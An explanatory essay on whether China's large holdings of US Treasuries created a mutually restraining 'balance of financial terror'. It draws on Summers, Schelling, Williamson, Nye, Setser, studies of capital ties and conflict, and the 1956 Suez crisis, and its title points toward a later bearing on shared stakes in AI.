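# US–China financial interdependence and the "balance of financial terror": did mutual exposure restrain either side, and what does it imply for shared stakes in AI?

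## How China came to lend to the United States, and what a financial hostage is

Between the early 2000s and 2013 the Chinese government became the largest foreign lender to the US government, eventually buying well over a trillion dollars' worth of bonds from a country it regarded as its main strategic rival. In 2004 the economist Lawrence Summers, who had been Treasury Secretary under Bill Clinton, called this arrangement a "balance of financial terror", and the name stuck. China could hurt the United States by pulling its money out, but the United States was relying on the fact that doing so would also hurt China.

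Economists and strategists still disagree about whether this exposure restrained either government. Some think it deterred both. Others think it gave one leverage over the other, though they disagree about which, and still others doubt that it gave either much power. The dispute matters for proposals to deliberately give rival powers stakes in each other's artificial intelligence, because those proposals rely on the same idea, that a government will not wreck something if losing it would seriously harm it.

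### Treasuries, Agency bonds and reserves

A Treasury is a loan to the US federal government that the lender can sell to someone else. Treasuries include bills, which run for up to a year, notes, which run for two to ten years, and bonds, which run for longer. A ten-year note with a face value of $1,000 might pay $40 a year. Those payments never change, but the price at which investors trade the note changes throughout the day. A buyer who pays $1,000 earns 4 percent a year, and this annual return is called the note's yield. If a large holder sells and the price drops to about $922, the next buyer pays less for the same $40 a year and the same $1,000 at the end, and so earns about 5 percent. Because the payments are fixed, a note's price and yield move in opposite directions.

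Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the move from 4 to 5 percent is 100 basis points. That move lowers the value of the ten-year note by about 8 percent, but lowers the value of a one-year bill by only about 1 percent. An owner who holds either until it matures still gets the full face value. When yields rise, the US government has to pay more interest on new borrowing, because new lenders will want the market rate, and interest rates on American mortgages and company debt tend to rise too.

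Agency bonds are the debt of mortgage companies that the US government sponsors, chiefly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which supported a large part of the American mortgage market. The bonds paid slightly more than Treasuries. Before 2008 they had no formal government guarantee, but most buyers assumed the government would back them.

Foreign exchange reserves are the foreign assets that a central bank holds. Countries keep them partly as insurance, to pay for imports and repay foreign debts if they can't get foreign currency elsewhere. An old rule of thumb is that reserves should cover three to six months of imports. China's reserves at the end of 2012 would have covered about 22 months, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *China's Holdings of U.S. Securities*. That is far more than insurance can explain, and the main reason is China's exchange rate.

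### From a trade surplus to a dollar bond

In 2004, a factory in Guangdong might sell $1 million of shoes to an American chain. The chain pays in dollars, but the factory needs renminbi, China's currency, to pay its workers, so it sells the dollars through a bank. Thousands of other exporters are also selling dollars for renminbi, as are foreign companies building plants in China and speculators who expect the renminbi to rise. Chinese importers need far fewer dollars than these sellers offer.

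Left alone, the glut of dollars would push the dollar down against the renminbi. Chinese shoes would then cost more in America, and foreign goods would cost less in China. The Chinese government did not want that, because exports were driving growth and employment. So the central bank, the People's Bank of China, bought however many dollars it took to hold the exchange rate at its target. The target was about 8.3 renminbi to the dollar until mid-2005, so the bank paid about 8.3 million newly created renminbi for the shoe factory's $1 million.

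New money on that scale risks causing inflation. To take the money back out of circulation, the central bank sold its own renminbi bonds to Chinese banks, which economists call sterilization. In effect, it was borrowing renminbi at home to hold dollars.

Dollars in cash earn no interest, so the central bank needed to invest them. Selling them for euros would have pushed the dollar down, undermining the policy that had led the bank to buy them. It therefore had to hold dollar assets, and few markets were large enough for such sums. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the American market for public and private debt securities was worth $33.7 trillion in 2011, more than twice the size of Japan's ($15.4 trillion) and over six times the size of Germany's ($5.3 trillion). Treasuries were also easy to sell and backed by the full credit of the US government.

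The United States, meanwhile, was running a current account deficit, which means it spent more abroad than it earned there and foreigners had to cover the gap by lending to it or buying its assets. The deficit reached $666 billion in 2004, about 5¾ percent of US output, according to *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (Bernanke 2005), a lecture Bernanke gave while a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Chinese bond purchases helped to cover the gap and kept American interest rates lower. This helped Americans keep buying shoes from the factory in Guangdong, which then had more dollars to sell.

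This lending was a bad investment for China, which was borrowing in a currency that nearly everyone expected to rise and lending in one that nearly everyone expected to fall. Summers (2006), in *Harnessing the Development Potential of Emerging Market Reserves*, estimated that developing countries earned perhaps 2 percent a year after inflation on short-term US government debt, and that a 10 percent rise in their currencies over five years would wipe out that return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The balance of financial terror, circa August 9, 2007* (2007) argued that China lost money every time it bought another dollar bond, but kept buying because stopping would hurt its exporters. The bonds were a by-product of a jobs policy. This matters for any theory that treats them as a weapon or a pledge, because nobody in Beijing had chosen the amount with either use in mind.

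### The build-up to 2013

China's holdings were modest at first. At the end of 2004, it held about $235 billion of Treasuries and $135 billion of Agency bonds, according to *Power and Financial Interdependence* (Setser 2024), a history of the relationship by a former US Treasury official. Figures from the Congressional Research Service cover the years that followed.

| End of year | China's reserves ($ billion) | Reserves as share of China's GDP | China's Treasuries ($ billion) |
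|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 403 | 24.6% | 159 |
| 2005 | 819 | 36.5% | 310 |
| 2007 | 1,528 | 45.2% | 478 |
| 2009 | 2,399 | 48.1% | 895 |
| 2010 | 2,847 | 48.4% | 1,160 |
| 2012 | 3,341 | 40.6% | 1,220 |

Between 2005 and 2007, China's reserves grew much faster than its Treasury holdings, and the difference went largely into mortgages. The reserves rose by roughly $250 billion in 2005, almost $300 billion in 2006 and over $450 billion in 2007. Setser notes that the US Treasury's net issue of notes over the same three fiscal years was $216 billion, $203 billion and $134 billion, so China could have bought every new note and still had money left over. It put much of the remainder into Agency bonds. By the middle of 2008 it owned $527 billion of long-term Agency bonds, slightly more than its $520 billion of Treasuries, but public debate at the time was almost entirely about the Treasuries.

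The official reserves also understated what the Chinese state held. Beijing had moved some of its dollars to the state banks to repair their finances, and had shifted more by ordering the banks to hold required reserves in foreign currency. Including those sums, Setser put the total above $2 trillion in mid-2008, when China's economy produced about $4 trillion a year.

China passed Japan as the largest foreign owner of Treasuries in September 2008. During the financial crisis it moved out of Agency bonds and into Treasuries. Its Treasury holdings peaked at about $1.32 trillion in November 2013, by the US Treasury's monthly count, before a long decline. That count can miss bonds that China keeps in a third country with a custodian, a financial institution that holds securities for their owner.

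### Summers's two speeches

Summers coined his phrase before most of the lending happened. He was president of Harvard when he used it in a speech at the Institute for International Economics in Washington on March 23, 2004. He thought it odd that the world's greatest power was also its greatest debtor, and asked whether the United States needed to depend so heavily on the choices of foreign governments, naming Japan as well as China. He conceded that neither had much reason to dump its Treasuries, because doing so would hurt its own economy, and he thought a prudent person therefore need not worry about the immediate future. But he said it "surely cannot be prudent" for the country to rely on "a kind of balance of financial terror" to hold back sales that would threaten its stability.

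So Summers accepted that the deterrent worked, at least for the moment, but he objected to building a country's financial stability on it. Private investors are numerous and respond to prices and returns, whereas a handful of governments may change course together or for political reasons. A calculation that restrains those governments one year may not restrain them in another.

Summers (2004) returned to the phrase on October 3 in *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Global Economy*, his Per Jacobsson Lecture, which is given each year alongside the meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He defined it as a situation in which the United States relied on other countries to keep financing its deficit because stopping would be costly for them. He acknowledged that the label might overdramatize the problem, but put the deficit at more than $600 billion a year, enough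 to absorb close to two-thirds of the combined surpluses of all surplus countries. He also cited economic models that projected it would reach 7.8 percent of US output by 2008.

The October lecture also described how the balance might fail without a deliberate attack. Asian governments were holding their currencies down, which fed American demands for protection against imports. If Congress put up barriers and Asian central banks then bought fewer Treasuries, American interest rates would rise, with effects well beyond the United States. GlobalMarkets' *Imbalances threaten world economy* reported at the time that Summers warned that fixed exchange rates create an "illusory sense of stability" that can shatter quickly. He wanted a coordinated adjustment in which Americans saved more and Asian currencies rose, and he thought the G20, which includes China, could arrange it better than the G7,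 which does not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he acknowledged in a later talk that the Cold War's balance of terror had been fairly stable and that the financial one had been too, up to then.

Setser calls the nuclear comparison arguably imprecise. The United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles, but China owned far more American bonds than the American government owned Chinese ones, so Washington could not have answered a Chinese sale with a comparable one. Instead of retaliation, China risked losing exports, because a move that damaged the US economy would cut American demand for Chinese goods. China depended on that demand much more than the United States depended on Chinese customers.

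In 2006, He and Zhang, two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that large trade surpluses and reserves had put Asian economies "in a position as hostage", since a sudden fall in the dollar would leave them with huge losses. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted the passage the following year. Economists have given the word "hostage" a fairly exact meaning.

### What makes a hostage

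Ancient enemies exchanged hostages by agreement, rather than seizing them as criminals do. Schelling recalled this custom in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* when he looked back on his own work on conflict, adding that enemies married their sons and daughters to one another and drank wine from the same glass for similar reasons. A king whose son lived at a rival's court had something to lose if he attacked, so the rival could believe his promise of peace. This benefited the king as well as the rival.

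Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, built this logic into a general theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his starkest example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper can't rely on that promise. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something shameful or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then reveal the secret if the prisoner talks, so the secret serves as a hostage that the prisoner hands over to gain his freedom.

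Nuclear deterrence fits the same pattern. An essay on arms control from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences compared two opposed nuclear forces that can each strike back to enemies who have traded hostages, since each side can reach the other's population. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) calls such a balance stable when neither side is tempted to launch a surprise attack and a false alarm will not set one off. Both tests also apply to finance. China might one day want to sell, or investors might mistake ordinary Chinese sales for the start of an attack and rush to sell first.

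A hostage here is an asset within another party's reach that its owner will lose if the owner misbehaves. When each side has such assets within the other's reach, they have a mutual hostage arrangement, which need not involve a person or a contract.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson brought the idea into the economics of business. He distinguished credible commitments, which support an alliance or an exchange, from credible threats, which belong to rivalry. Both usually depend on investments that the investor cannot easily undo. China's holdings of US bonds could be read as a commitment, because they gave Beijing a reason for restraint, or as a threat, because Beijing could dump them on the market. Much of the later argument is about which reading is right.

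Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, analysed the use of hostages in business contracts. Suppose a supplier must spend 30 on equipment that is useless for anything else and then 50 to make the product, so it charges 80. The buyer orders in advance but can cancel. If cancelling is free, the buyer will cancel whenever the product turns out to be worth less than 80 to it, leaving the supplier with useless equipment. Suppose instead that the buyer posts a bond of 30, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The buyer will then take delivery whenever the product is worth more than 50 to it, which is exactly when the product is worth making, and the supplier breaks even either way. In this simple setting the ideal hostage is money, because the forfeited bond covers the supplier's loss.

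Money also gives the supplier a motive to cheat. It might pretend to have bought the equipment, provoke a breach on some technicality and pocket the bond. Williamson illustrates his remedy with a king who cherishes two daughters equally and has to send one away as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and her captor would have less reason to keep her. On this reasoning, the best hostage is something the giver values highly and the holder does not value at all. Williamson makes this point about hostages that serve only to show that the giver is reliable. If the hostage must also compensate the holder for a broken deal, it has to be worth something to the holder.

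A Treasury security is nearly the opposite of the ugly princess, because the United States is the debtor. If it refused to pay China, it would save whatever China lost, before counting the damage to its credit with other lenders. China therefore had to worry that the United States would be tempted to default, as well as about its own temptations.

### When a hostage restrains

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) shows how large a hostage must be in a simple game with two players. The first player decides whether to trust the second, who then either honours that trust and receives R, or abuses it and receives a larger amount, T. If nothing else is at stake, the second player will cheat. The first player expects this and refuses to trust, which leaves both worse off than an honest deal would. Now suppose the second player can first post a hostage that is worth K to him and that he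 loses if he cheats. He will honour the first player's trust if K is greater than T − R, the extra he would gain by cheating, regardless of what the hostage is worth to the first player.

That version takes it for granted that the cheat always loses the hostage. Between states this is seldom certain, so the condition needs a probability. A state holds back from a hostile act when its gain from the act is smaller than the loss it would suffer times the chance that the loss follows:

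gain < chance of loss × size of loss

Suppose a government expects to gain $60 billion from a hostile act and has $500 billion of bonds within its rival's reach. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the bonds, the expected loss is $50 billion and it goes ahead. If it sees a one-in-five chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and it holds back. Moving the bonds somewhere safer would remove this restraint, just as facing a weaker rival would.

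The chance is the government's own estimate, whatever its rival intends. Only losses that the act would cause should count, because a government that expects to lose its bonds anyway has no reason to hold back to protect them. Some gains have no sensible dollar value; a leadership that regards Taiwan as lost national territory may not weigh it against a bond portfolio at all. For a balance between two countries, the condition has to hold for both, and the numbers may differ greatly between them.

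The losses come about in two ways. An automatic loss follows from the hostile act itself, without any decision in Washington. If China holds $1.2 trillion of Treasuries and quickly sells $200 billion of them, and prices drop by a hypothetical 3 percent as a result, its remaining $1 trillion loses $30 billion in market value. The Congressional Research Service reports that this loss is a common argument against fearing a sale, along with the slower damage to Chinese exports if the American economy suffered.

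An imposed loss happens only if the other side decides to inflict it. The US government could freeze China's Treasuries by ordering the institutions that hold them not to let China sell them or collect the proceeds. China would still own them on paper. Setser describes growing Chinese concern about such sanctions.

When a loss is automatic, the chance in the formula is close to one, but only particular acts trigger the loss. China loses money if it sells bonds and their price falls. A blockade or a cyberattack would bring no such loss unless it also upset the bond market. Washington could answer almost any act with a freeze, and the sum at risk might be the whole portfolio, but the threat restrains Beijing only as far as Beijing believes that an American president would carry it out and accept the consequences. Summers's argument in 2004 rested on automatic losses alone. He said that the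 harm selling would do to their own economies held the sellers back, and he did not mention a freeze.

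## The view that both sides were deterred

Summers thought it imprudent to rely on a seller of Treasuries being deterred by its own losses. Other writers found those losses reassuring because they thought China would not sell if selling badly hurt China too. They also thought both governments had good reason to treat each other carefully.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, made this argument in a column that The Moscow Times (2010) ran as *The Dollar and the Dragon*. If China brought the United States to its knees by selling its dollars, he wrote, it might bring itself to its ankles. The argument is that China could do serious harm by selling but would lose savings and export customers, and that neither government acted because both understood this.

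### Knees and ankles

*What Will China Do With All That Money?*, a Washington Post commentary from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, appeared after Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led a delegation to Beijing in late 2006. At the time, China had more than $1 trillion of reserves, about $400 billion of it in Treasuries. The commentary predicted that if China sold those Treasuries and stopped lending, American interest rates would soar and the dollar would plummet. It called this a "financial first strike" and concluded that China was "deterred" from launching it. That conclusion requires only that both governments believe the forecast, even if it is wrong.

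China's own losses would come through its reserves and its exports. In *U.S. Debt to China*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Drezner (2010) estimated that a 10 percent rise in the renminbi would cause a paper loss on the reserves equal to 3 percent of China's GDP. Chinese exporters would also suffer, and they could not easily replace foreign customers with households at home, since forecasters expected consumption to stay below 40 percent of GDP for the next fifteen years. The Hudson commentary counted 40 percent of China's GDP as at risk, but that figure covered everything China earned from its international connections, and a quarrel with one customer would not have eliminated all of it.

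Fear of losing exports probably deterred China more than fear of losses on its reserves. The renminbi was likely to rise anyway, so China was going to take much of the currency loss whether or not it sold, which may even have been a reason to sell early. But China could avoid the job losses, and the unrest that Nye thought would follow, by keeping its bonds.

Nye (2010), in *American and Chinese Power after the Financial Crisis*, supplied the theory behind the quip. He distinguished sensitivity, which is how quickly and strongly trouble in one country affects another, from vulnerability, which is how much a country would lose by changing the arrangement. The Asian financial crisis cut half a percent off American growth in 1998, but the economy was booming and could withstand the loss. Indonesia's economy suffered severely, and political conflict followed. Both countries were sensitive, but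 Indonesia was far more vulnerable. Nye argued that the less dependent country has power over the other, as long as both value the relationship.

Nye thought the United States and China depended on each other about equally, because Americans relied on Chinese lending while Chinese exporters relied on American customers. He saw a precedent in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's deficits made the United States dependent on Japanese capital and some people thought Japan had gained tremendous power over it. But Japan's economy was little more than half the size of the American one, and Japan needed the American market more than the United States needed Japan's. In an article for China-US Focus, Nye wrote that there is little power in a relationship where both sides depend on each other equally. He still thought each could hurt the other badly, but not without being hurt in return. He didn't estimate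 what a break would cost either country, so his claim that the two dependences balanced is a judgment.

Both governments could easily have known the argument. Summers had run the US Treasury, and China Daily (2010), an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state, printed Nye's case. In February 2010, some senior Chinese officers called for a bond sale to punish the US for selling arms to Taiwan, but the government did not take up the idea. Yi Gang, who headed the agency that manages China's reserves, said that China bought Treasuries as a market investment and did not want to politicize them.

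Deterrence may explain why China did not attack, but there are other possible explanations. A deterred government wants to do something but holds back for fear of the consequences. China had bought its bonds to keep its currency cheap, and as long as it wanted a cheap currency it had no reason to dump them, whether or not selling was dangerous. The officers did want to sell, but Drezner remarked that such threats always seemed to come from people with no influence over Chinese foreign economic policy. Yi's answer could have come from a government that feared the consequences of selling or from one that had never considered it.

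The case that the United States was deterred is weaker. Nye explained why China would not sell, but said much less about what Washington would have done if it had felt safer. Most likely, it would have imposed a broad tariff on Chinese goods, which might have automatically raised American interest rates through the chain of events that Summers had described. But Nye also listed tariffs among the ways Washington might respond to a Chinese sale. If fear of higher interest rates was enough to stop Washington from imposing tariffs, the threat of tariffs could not have done much to restrain Beijing.

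### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nye likened the arrangement to mutually assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither did. Setser is right that Washington had no comparable stock of Chinese bonds to sell, but deterrence requires only that each side can inflict a loss the other won't accept, whatever form that loss takes. The mismatch matters more in small disputes. If China sold $50 billion of Treasuries as a warning, the United States could not respond in kind. It would have to let the sale pass or use a different measure, such as a tariff or an asset freeze, which Beijing might take as an escalation.

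In one respect, the financial deterrent looks more reliable than the nuclear one. A nuclear power can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive the first attack. A slump in American demand for Chinese goods would punish China for a financial attack without any order from Washington. The Hudson commentary called the arrangement a "doomsday machine" because this punishment would follow automatically.

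A balance that depends on imposed losses is less stable. China can avoid a freeze on its bonds by selling them before a crisis, and Washington can prevent the sale by freezing them first. Once both governments expect a serious conflict, each therefore has a reason to move first. Schelling considered a balance stable if neither side was tempted to strike first, and a balance that depends on freezes does badly on that test.

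Financial damage can also build more slowly than nuclear damage. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Bond prices can fall faster than that, but lost export orders may take months to close a factory, which leaves time for the two governments to talk and for the Federal Reserve to buy bonds. China might even escape punishment altogether if it reduced its holdings slowly enough. It could let its Treasuries mature over several years and put the money elsewhere without alarming investors. Nye expected both countries to look for ways to reduce their vulnerability. Countries can't gradually reduce their exposure to nuclear attack in the same way, because they can't move their cities out of range.

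Unlike a missile launch, a financial attack can be reversed, because a central bank can buy bonds back and a president can lift a freeze. It can also be any size. China could sell a fiftieth of its holdings to show displeasure and then stop. Both features make an attack less terrible and therefore more tempting.

Only a few people can order a nuclear launch. China's leaders likewise controlled the decision to sell, although Drezner described a fierce rivalry among finance ministry, central bank and development bank officials over who should manage the portfolio. But they could not control the consequences, because private investors might sell too. If a Chinese sale caused a recession, Americans would buy fewer Chinese goods whatever the president wanted, so the president could not offer to end this punishment in exchange for a concession.

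The biggest difference is that a nuclear war could have destroyed both countries, while a financial one might have caused a deep recession. Fear of a recession could well stop a government from punishing an arms sale, but it is much less likely to stop leaders who think they are fighting for national territory or their own survival.

### Do capital ties reduce conflict?

If financial exposure makes governments careful, countries with more of it should have fewer military disputes with each other. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) tested this on pairs of countries from 1951 to 1985, limiting the sample to neighbours and pairs that included a major power. A pair began a militarized dispute, anything from a threat of force to a war, in 622 of about 21,000 pair-years.

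They then estimated how the risk of a new dispute varied with the countries' openness to capital, controlling for trade, democracy, alliances, military power and economic growth. One measure was foreign direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories, relative to the size of the economy. The other was based on how many restrictions a government placed on foreign payments and the movement of money. Each pair of countries received the score of its less exposed or less open member.

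For two neighbours with no alliance and average scores on most other measures, the estimated risk of a new dispute was 1.05 percent a year. Raising both capital measures by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries differ, lowered the estimate to 0.28 percent. Also raising trade by one standard deviation and putting both countries in the same currency area lowered it to 0.13 percent.

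These are large effects, but investment figures were so scarce that the model behind them used only 2,133 pair-years, about a tenth of the full sample. The missing countries were probably not missing at random, and the years fall almost entirely within the Cold War. A bigger problem for the balance of financial terror is that neither measure records how much the two countries had invested in each other. A country with heavy Dutch investment would count as exposed in a dispute with Peru. The study also leaves out holdings of foreign bonds, because Gartzke and colleagues found the data too limited. It is evidence that countries open to foreign capital fight less, but it doesn't show that a creditor and its debtor do.

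In the study, pairs of countries in which one pegged its currency to the other's tended to have more disputes, though the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the model. This complicates applying the study to China, which pegged its currency to the dollar until mid-2005. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that colonial ties and resented dependence explain the result, and speculate that newer pegs may be more benign.

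They also doubt that fear of economic loss explains the peaceful pattern, and use a bargaining example to show why. Countries A and B are quarrelling over $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it all. Fighting costs A $20 and costs B between nothing and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows its own cost. A offers B $30, which B accepts if fighting would cost it at least $20, so the chance of a fight is one half. If each country also gets $10 from economic ties that a fight would destroy, B is more eager to avoid one, and A cuts its offer to $20. Accepting still gives B $30 in total, so the chance of a fight remains one half, and A has used B's reluctance to fight to get a better deal.

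That result depends on how A chooses its offer. Gartzke and colleagues have A offer what an average B would just accept, which ignores A's own losses from fighting. With the same numbers, A does best by offering $40, with or without the economic ties. B then fights one time in four without the ties and never with them. With the ties, A has $10 of its own to lose, so it won't risk a lower offer. In this example, fear of economic loss does make peace more likely, because both countries have something to lose and both act on it.

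Gartzke and colleagues accept that such losses may deter minor clashes, but think financial ties help mainly by letting governments show resolve without fighting. A government that damages a tie it values proves that it would rather lose money than give way, and its opponent can then settle before fighting starts. This is almost the reverse of the balance of financial terror, in which both sides are safe because neither dares to damage the tie.

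Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for this signalling in six cases where it was most likely to occur and be visible. They searched press reports, government documents and other sources to see whether the people involved took market losses as evidence of resolve. They concluded that signalling through markets may operate in major conflicts but probably explains little of the link between open capital markets and peace. Six cases are too few to estimate an effect size, and officials may draw conclusions that they never write down. Still, weak support in the cases most likely to show signalling is evidence against it, and the link remains without a settled explanation.

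### Central banks before 1914

The outbreak of war in 1914 is a hard case for the view that financial ties keep the peace, because the central banks of the European powers that fought had repeatedly rescued one another. In 1898 the Bank of England and the Bank of France helped Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, and German commercial banks, according to an account by the economic historian Barry Eichengreen that Drezner quotes. During another crisis in 1906 and 1907, the French and German central banks supported the Bank of England, and the Russian State Bank shipped gold to Berlin to replenish German reserves.

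One reply is that the cooperation was already failing. Drezner dates the breakdown from the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany came close to war over Morocco. The Reichsbank then began to hoard gold to prepare for war. On this reading, the countries that went to war in 1914 were no longer close financial partners.

The reply preserves the correlation but weakens the claim that finance kept the peace. If central banks stop helping one another once their governments expect war, their cooperation is a sign of peace rather than a cause of it. Drezner himself concludes that strategic rivalry and monetary cooperation were largely unrelated, since central bankers went on cooperating while foreign ministers manoeuvred against each other.

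Gartzke and colleagues use the same crisis as an example of finance preventing a war. After negotiations broke down in July 1911, France and Britain began withdrawing money from German banks. By September, a financial crisis threatened Germany's ability to keep its currency convertible into gold, and in November it accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. Both accounts can be true, since Germany gave way in 1911 and then built up its gold before the next confrontation. If the withdrawals were one reason for that buildup, the financial pressure that helped keep the peace in 1911 also made such pressure less effective the next time.

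Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied the years from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars, and found that trade ties were associated with more conflict. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that the result comes from how Barbieri measured interdependence. They also cite later work that found the pattern only among pairs of non-neighbouring countries that did not include a major power.

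Nye did not expect the balance between the United States and China to stay the same. He warned that it did not guarantee stability, partly because accidents could have unintended consequences. He also expected China to rely less on exports as its own consumers bought more, and thought its leaders might then feel less dependent on the American market.

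## The view that China held the United States hostage

Nye judged that the United States and China depended on each other about equally. Setser (2008), in *Sovereign Wealth and Sovereign Power*, used the same theory but concluded that, although both countries would suffer if China stopped lending, the United States would probably suffer more. In his view, China's ability to damage American financial stability by withdrawing its credit gave it potential leverage over American policy.

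### What a debtor gives up

In 2007 the United States ran a current account deficit of about $750 billion, or 5.5 percent of its output. Setser expected that if China, Russia and the Gulf states stopped financing it, the dollar would fall sharply and American interest rates would rise. The government would then find it much harder to pay for its military and diplomatic role abroad without sacrifices at home that voters would reject.

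Countries that issued a reserve currency had usually had more power than those that held it, because a small country could not sell its reserves without endangering itself. But by 2008, most of the large holders had far more than they needed for safety. They could stop buying at little risk, and buying less would help them control inflation. They could also switch to the euro. In the 1960s, Germany and Japan could have pressured Washington by demanding gold for their dollars, but they were reluctant because they relied on American military protection, a reason for restraint that China and Russia did not have.

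The usual reply is that China would lose heavily on its own bonds if it sold them, but Setser thought that loss was coming anyway and that each new purchase made it bigger. If the renminbi was undervalued by 33 percent, China could expect to lose over 5 percent of a year's GDP on the reserves it added in 2007 alone. By comparison, the Marshall Plan cost American taxpayers about 1.1 percent of GDP a year. If China's foreign holdings reached $3 trillion by the end of 2009, a rise in the renminbi that corrected the same undervaluation would cost it $1 trillion.

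These figures leave out the harm to China's exporters. Setser pointed out that China already sold more to Europe than to the United States, but letting the renminbi rise against every currency would have made its goods more expensive in Europe too.

Setser also expected debt to make it harder for the United States to impose financial sanctions, because nobody would rely on a large net borrower for financing. That forecast has not held up well. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets.

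### Pressure without a sale

Most discussion of Chinese leverage was about what would happen if China dumped its bonds, which Setser called the "nuclear option". He thought milder measures were more likely. China could sell risky American assets and buy safe ones, which would disrupt part of the market without moving the exchange rate or directly hurting Chinese exporters. It could keep buying dollars to hold down the renminbi but immediately exchange them for euros. Or it could stop buying foreign currency altogether. Setser estimated that the Chinese state's foreign assets grew by $600 billion in 2007 and thought they might grow by $800 billion in 2008. At that pace, a halt in buying might hurt the United States almost as much as selling.

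Even without an open threat from China, American officials might quietly avoid positions that would annoy an important creditor. Setser found this sort of influence more credible than an open threat. During a dispute over Taiwan, for example, a few small Chinese sales might lead traders to expect bigger ones and drive up Treasury yields. A president who foresaw this might decide to avoid the dispute.

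Influence of this kind is hard to detect because it can keep a policy from being proposed at all. Drezner looked for Chinese gains and found that, by early 2010, China's wishes had had no appreciable effect on American policy towards Taiwan, Iran, trade or the budget. He thought China's money had, at most, led to some softer language on human rights and a delay in a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan leader whom Beijing regards as a separatist. Both fit Setser's account, but a new administration could have had other reasons for wanting a calm start with Beijing.

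Setser conceded in 2008 that the arrangement had so far constrained the creditors far more obviously than the debtor. China and Russia had bought US debt that helped pay for the Iraq war, even though they opposed the United States over the war at the United Nations. His claim was about what could happen next, and he based it on history.

### Suez, 1956

The Suez Canal features twice in that history. In the 1870s Egypt's ruler sold his stake in the canal to the British government to cover his personal debts. When Egypt then had trouble paying its public debt, Britain and France took control of its treasury, and by 1882 Britain had full political control of the country. In 1956 Britain itself depended on a creditor.

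Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt at the end of October, and Britain and France joined the attack two days later. The United States opposed the invasion and sponsored a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

Britain was vulnerable because it had promised to keep the pound at $2.80. When people wanted to sell more pounds than others would buy at that price, the Bank of England had to buy the surplus with dollars from its reserves. Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that the Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve, because it thought traders would take anything less as a sign that Britain might have to devalue. Traders who sold pounds at $2.80 could buy them back more cheaply after a devaluation, and would lose very little if none came.

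Britain had a current account surplus throughout 1956, but it lost dollars because people were selling pounds. The government did not want to devalue the pound, partly because it had to buy oil with dollars while the Suez Canal was closed and partly because other countries held pounds as reserves.

Britain's reserves fell slowly until the invasion and much faster afterwards. On November 6 the British cabinet met to consider a ceasefire. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) of reserves in a week and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was helping to dump pounds. According to the historian Kunz (1990), the real loss was $85 million and the Federal Reserve claim was untrue. Kunz thinks Macmillan knew his figure was wrong, though other research disputes that he lied. Macmillan was right that Washington would block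 a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The cabinet agreed to the ceasefire.

Macmillan assumed that a ceasefire would be enough to get American help, and he started looking for dollars. In mid-November he met the American ambassador, Aldrich, whose *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State* sets out the plan. Macmillan hoped to borrow $600 million against American securities that the British Treasury owned, and another $400 million or $500 million from the IMF. But he was afraid to approach Washington on his own because the news might further reduce confidence in the pound.

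On November 22 he wrote to George Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, warning that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists (The National Archives, *Suez and the United States*). Boughton writes that Humphrey responded to such appeals by saying the United States would help once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". That meant taking its troops out of Egypt.

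Macmillan also had to publish the November figures on December 4, and they would show that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On December 3 the cabinet agreed to withdraw all British troops by December 22. The same day, Humphrey dropped his objections to a large loan and surprised his British visitors by proposing one of $1.3 billion. Britain would draw $561 million from the IMF at once and could call on the remaining $739 million if needed. The next day Macmillan told Parliament that the reserves had fallen by $279 million in a month, but he could also announce that Britain was going to the IMF, and the crisis was over.

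Setser was struck by how little the United States had to do. It reduced its own holdings of pounds by only about $11 million between the end of September and the end of December, while Britain faced a drain of $450 million from September to November. Private sellers caused the drain, and Washington only had to refuse to help. This is an example of compellence, which means making another state change what it is already doing, whereas deterrence means keeping it from acting in the first place.

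### What carries over to a country that borrows in its own currency

Britain lost because it was running out of dollars. The United States can't run out of dollars in the same way. It has not promised to hold the dollar at any particular price, so if foreigners sell, the dollar falls and the government doesn't have to spend reserves to defend it. A cheaper dollar doesn't make American debts harder to repay, because they are in dollars. Setser accepted all this, and noted that the loss of purchasing power would fall on the foreign creditors. The United States therefore had no equivalent of the $2 billion floor that Macmillan had to admit in December Britain had fallen below.

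Other parts of the British case apply better to the United States. The United States had a large deficit to finance, while Britain had a surplus, so a refusal to lend would affect Americans even without an attack on the dollar. Setser also warned that private investors might make things worse, as they did for the pound, by selling whatever China was selling instead of buying it cheaply. But the result would be a weaker dollar and higher interest rates, which a government can endure for much longer than a lack of money to pay for imports.

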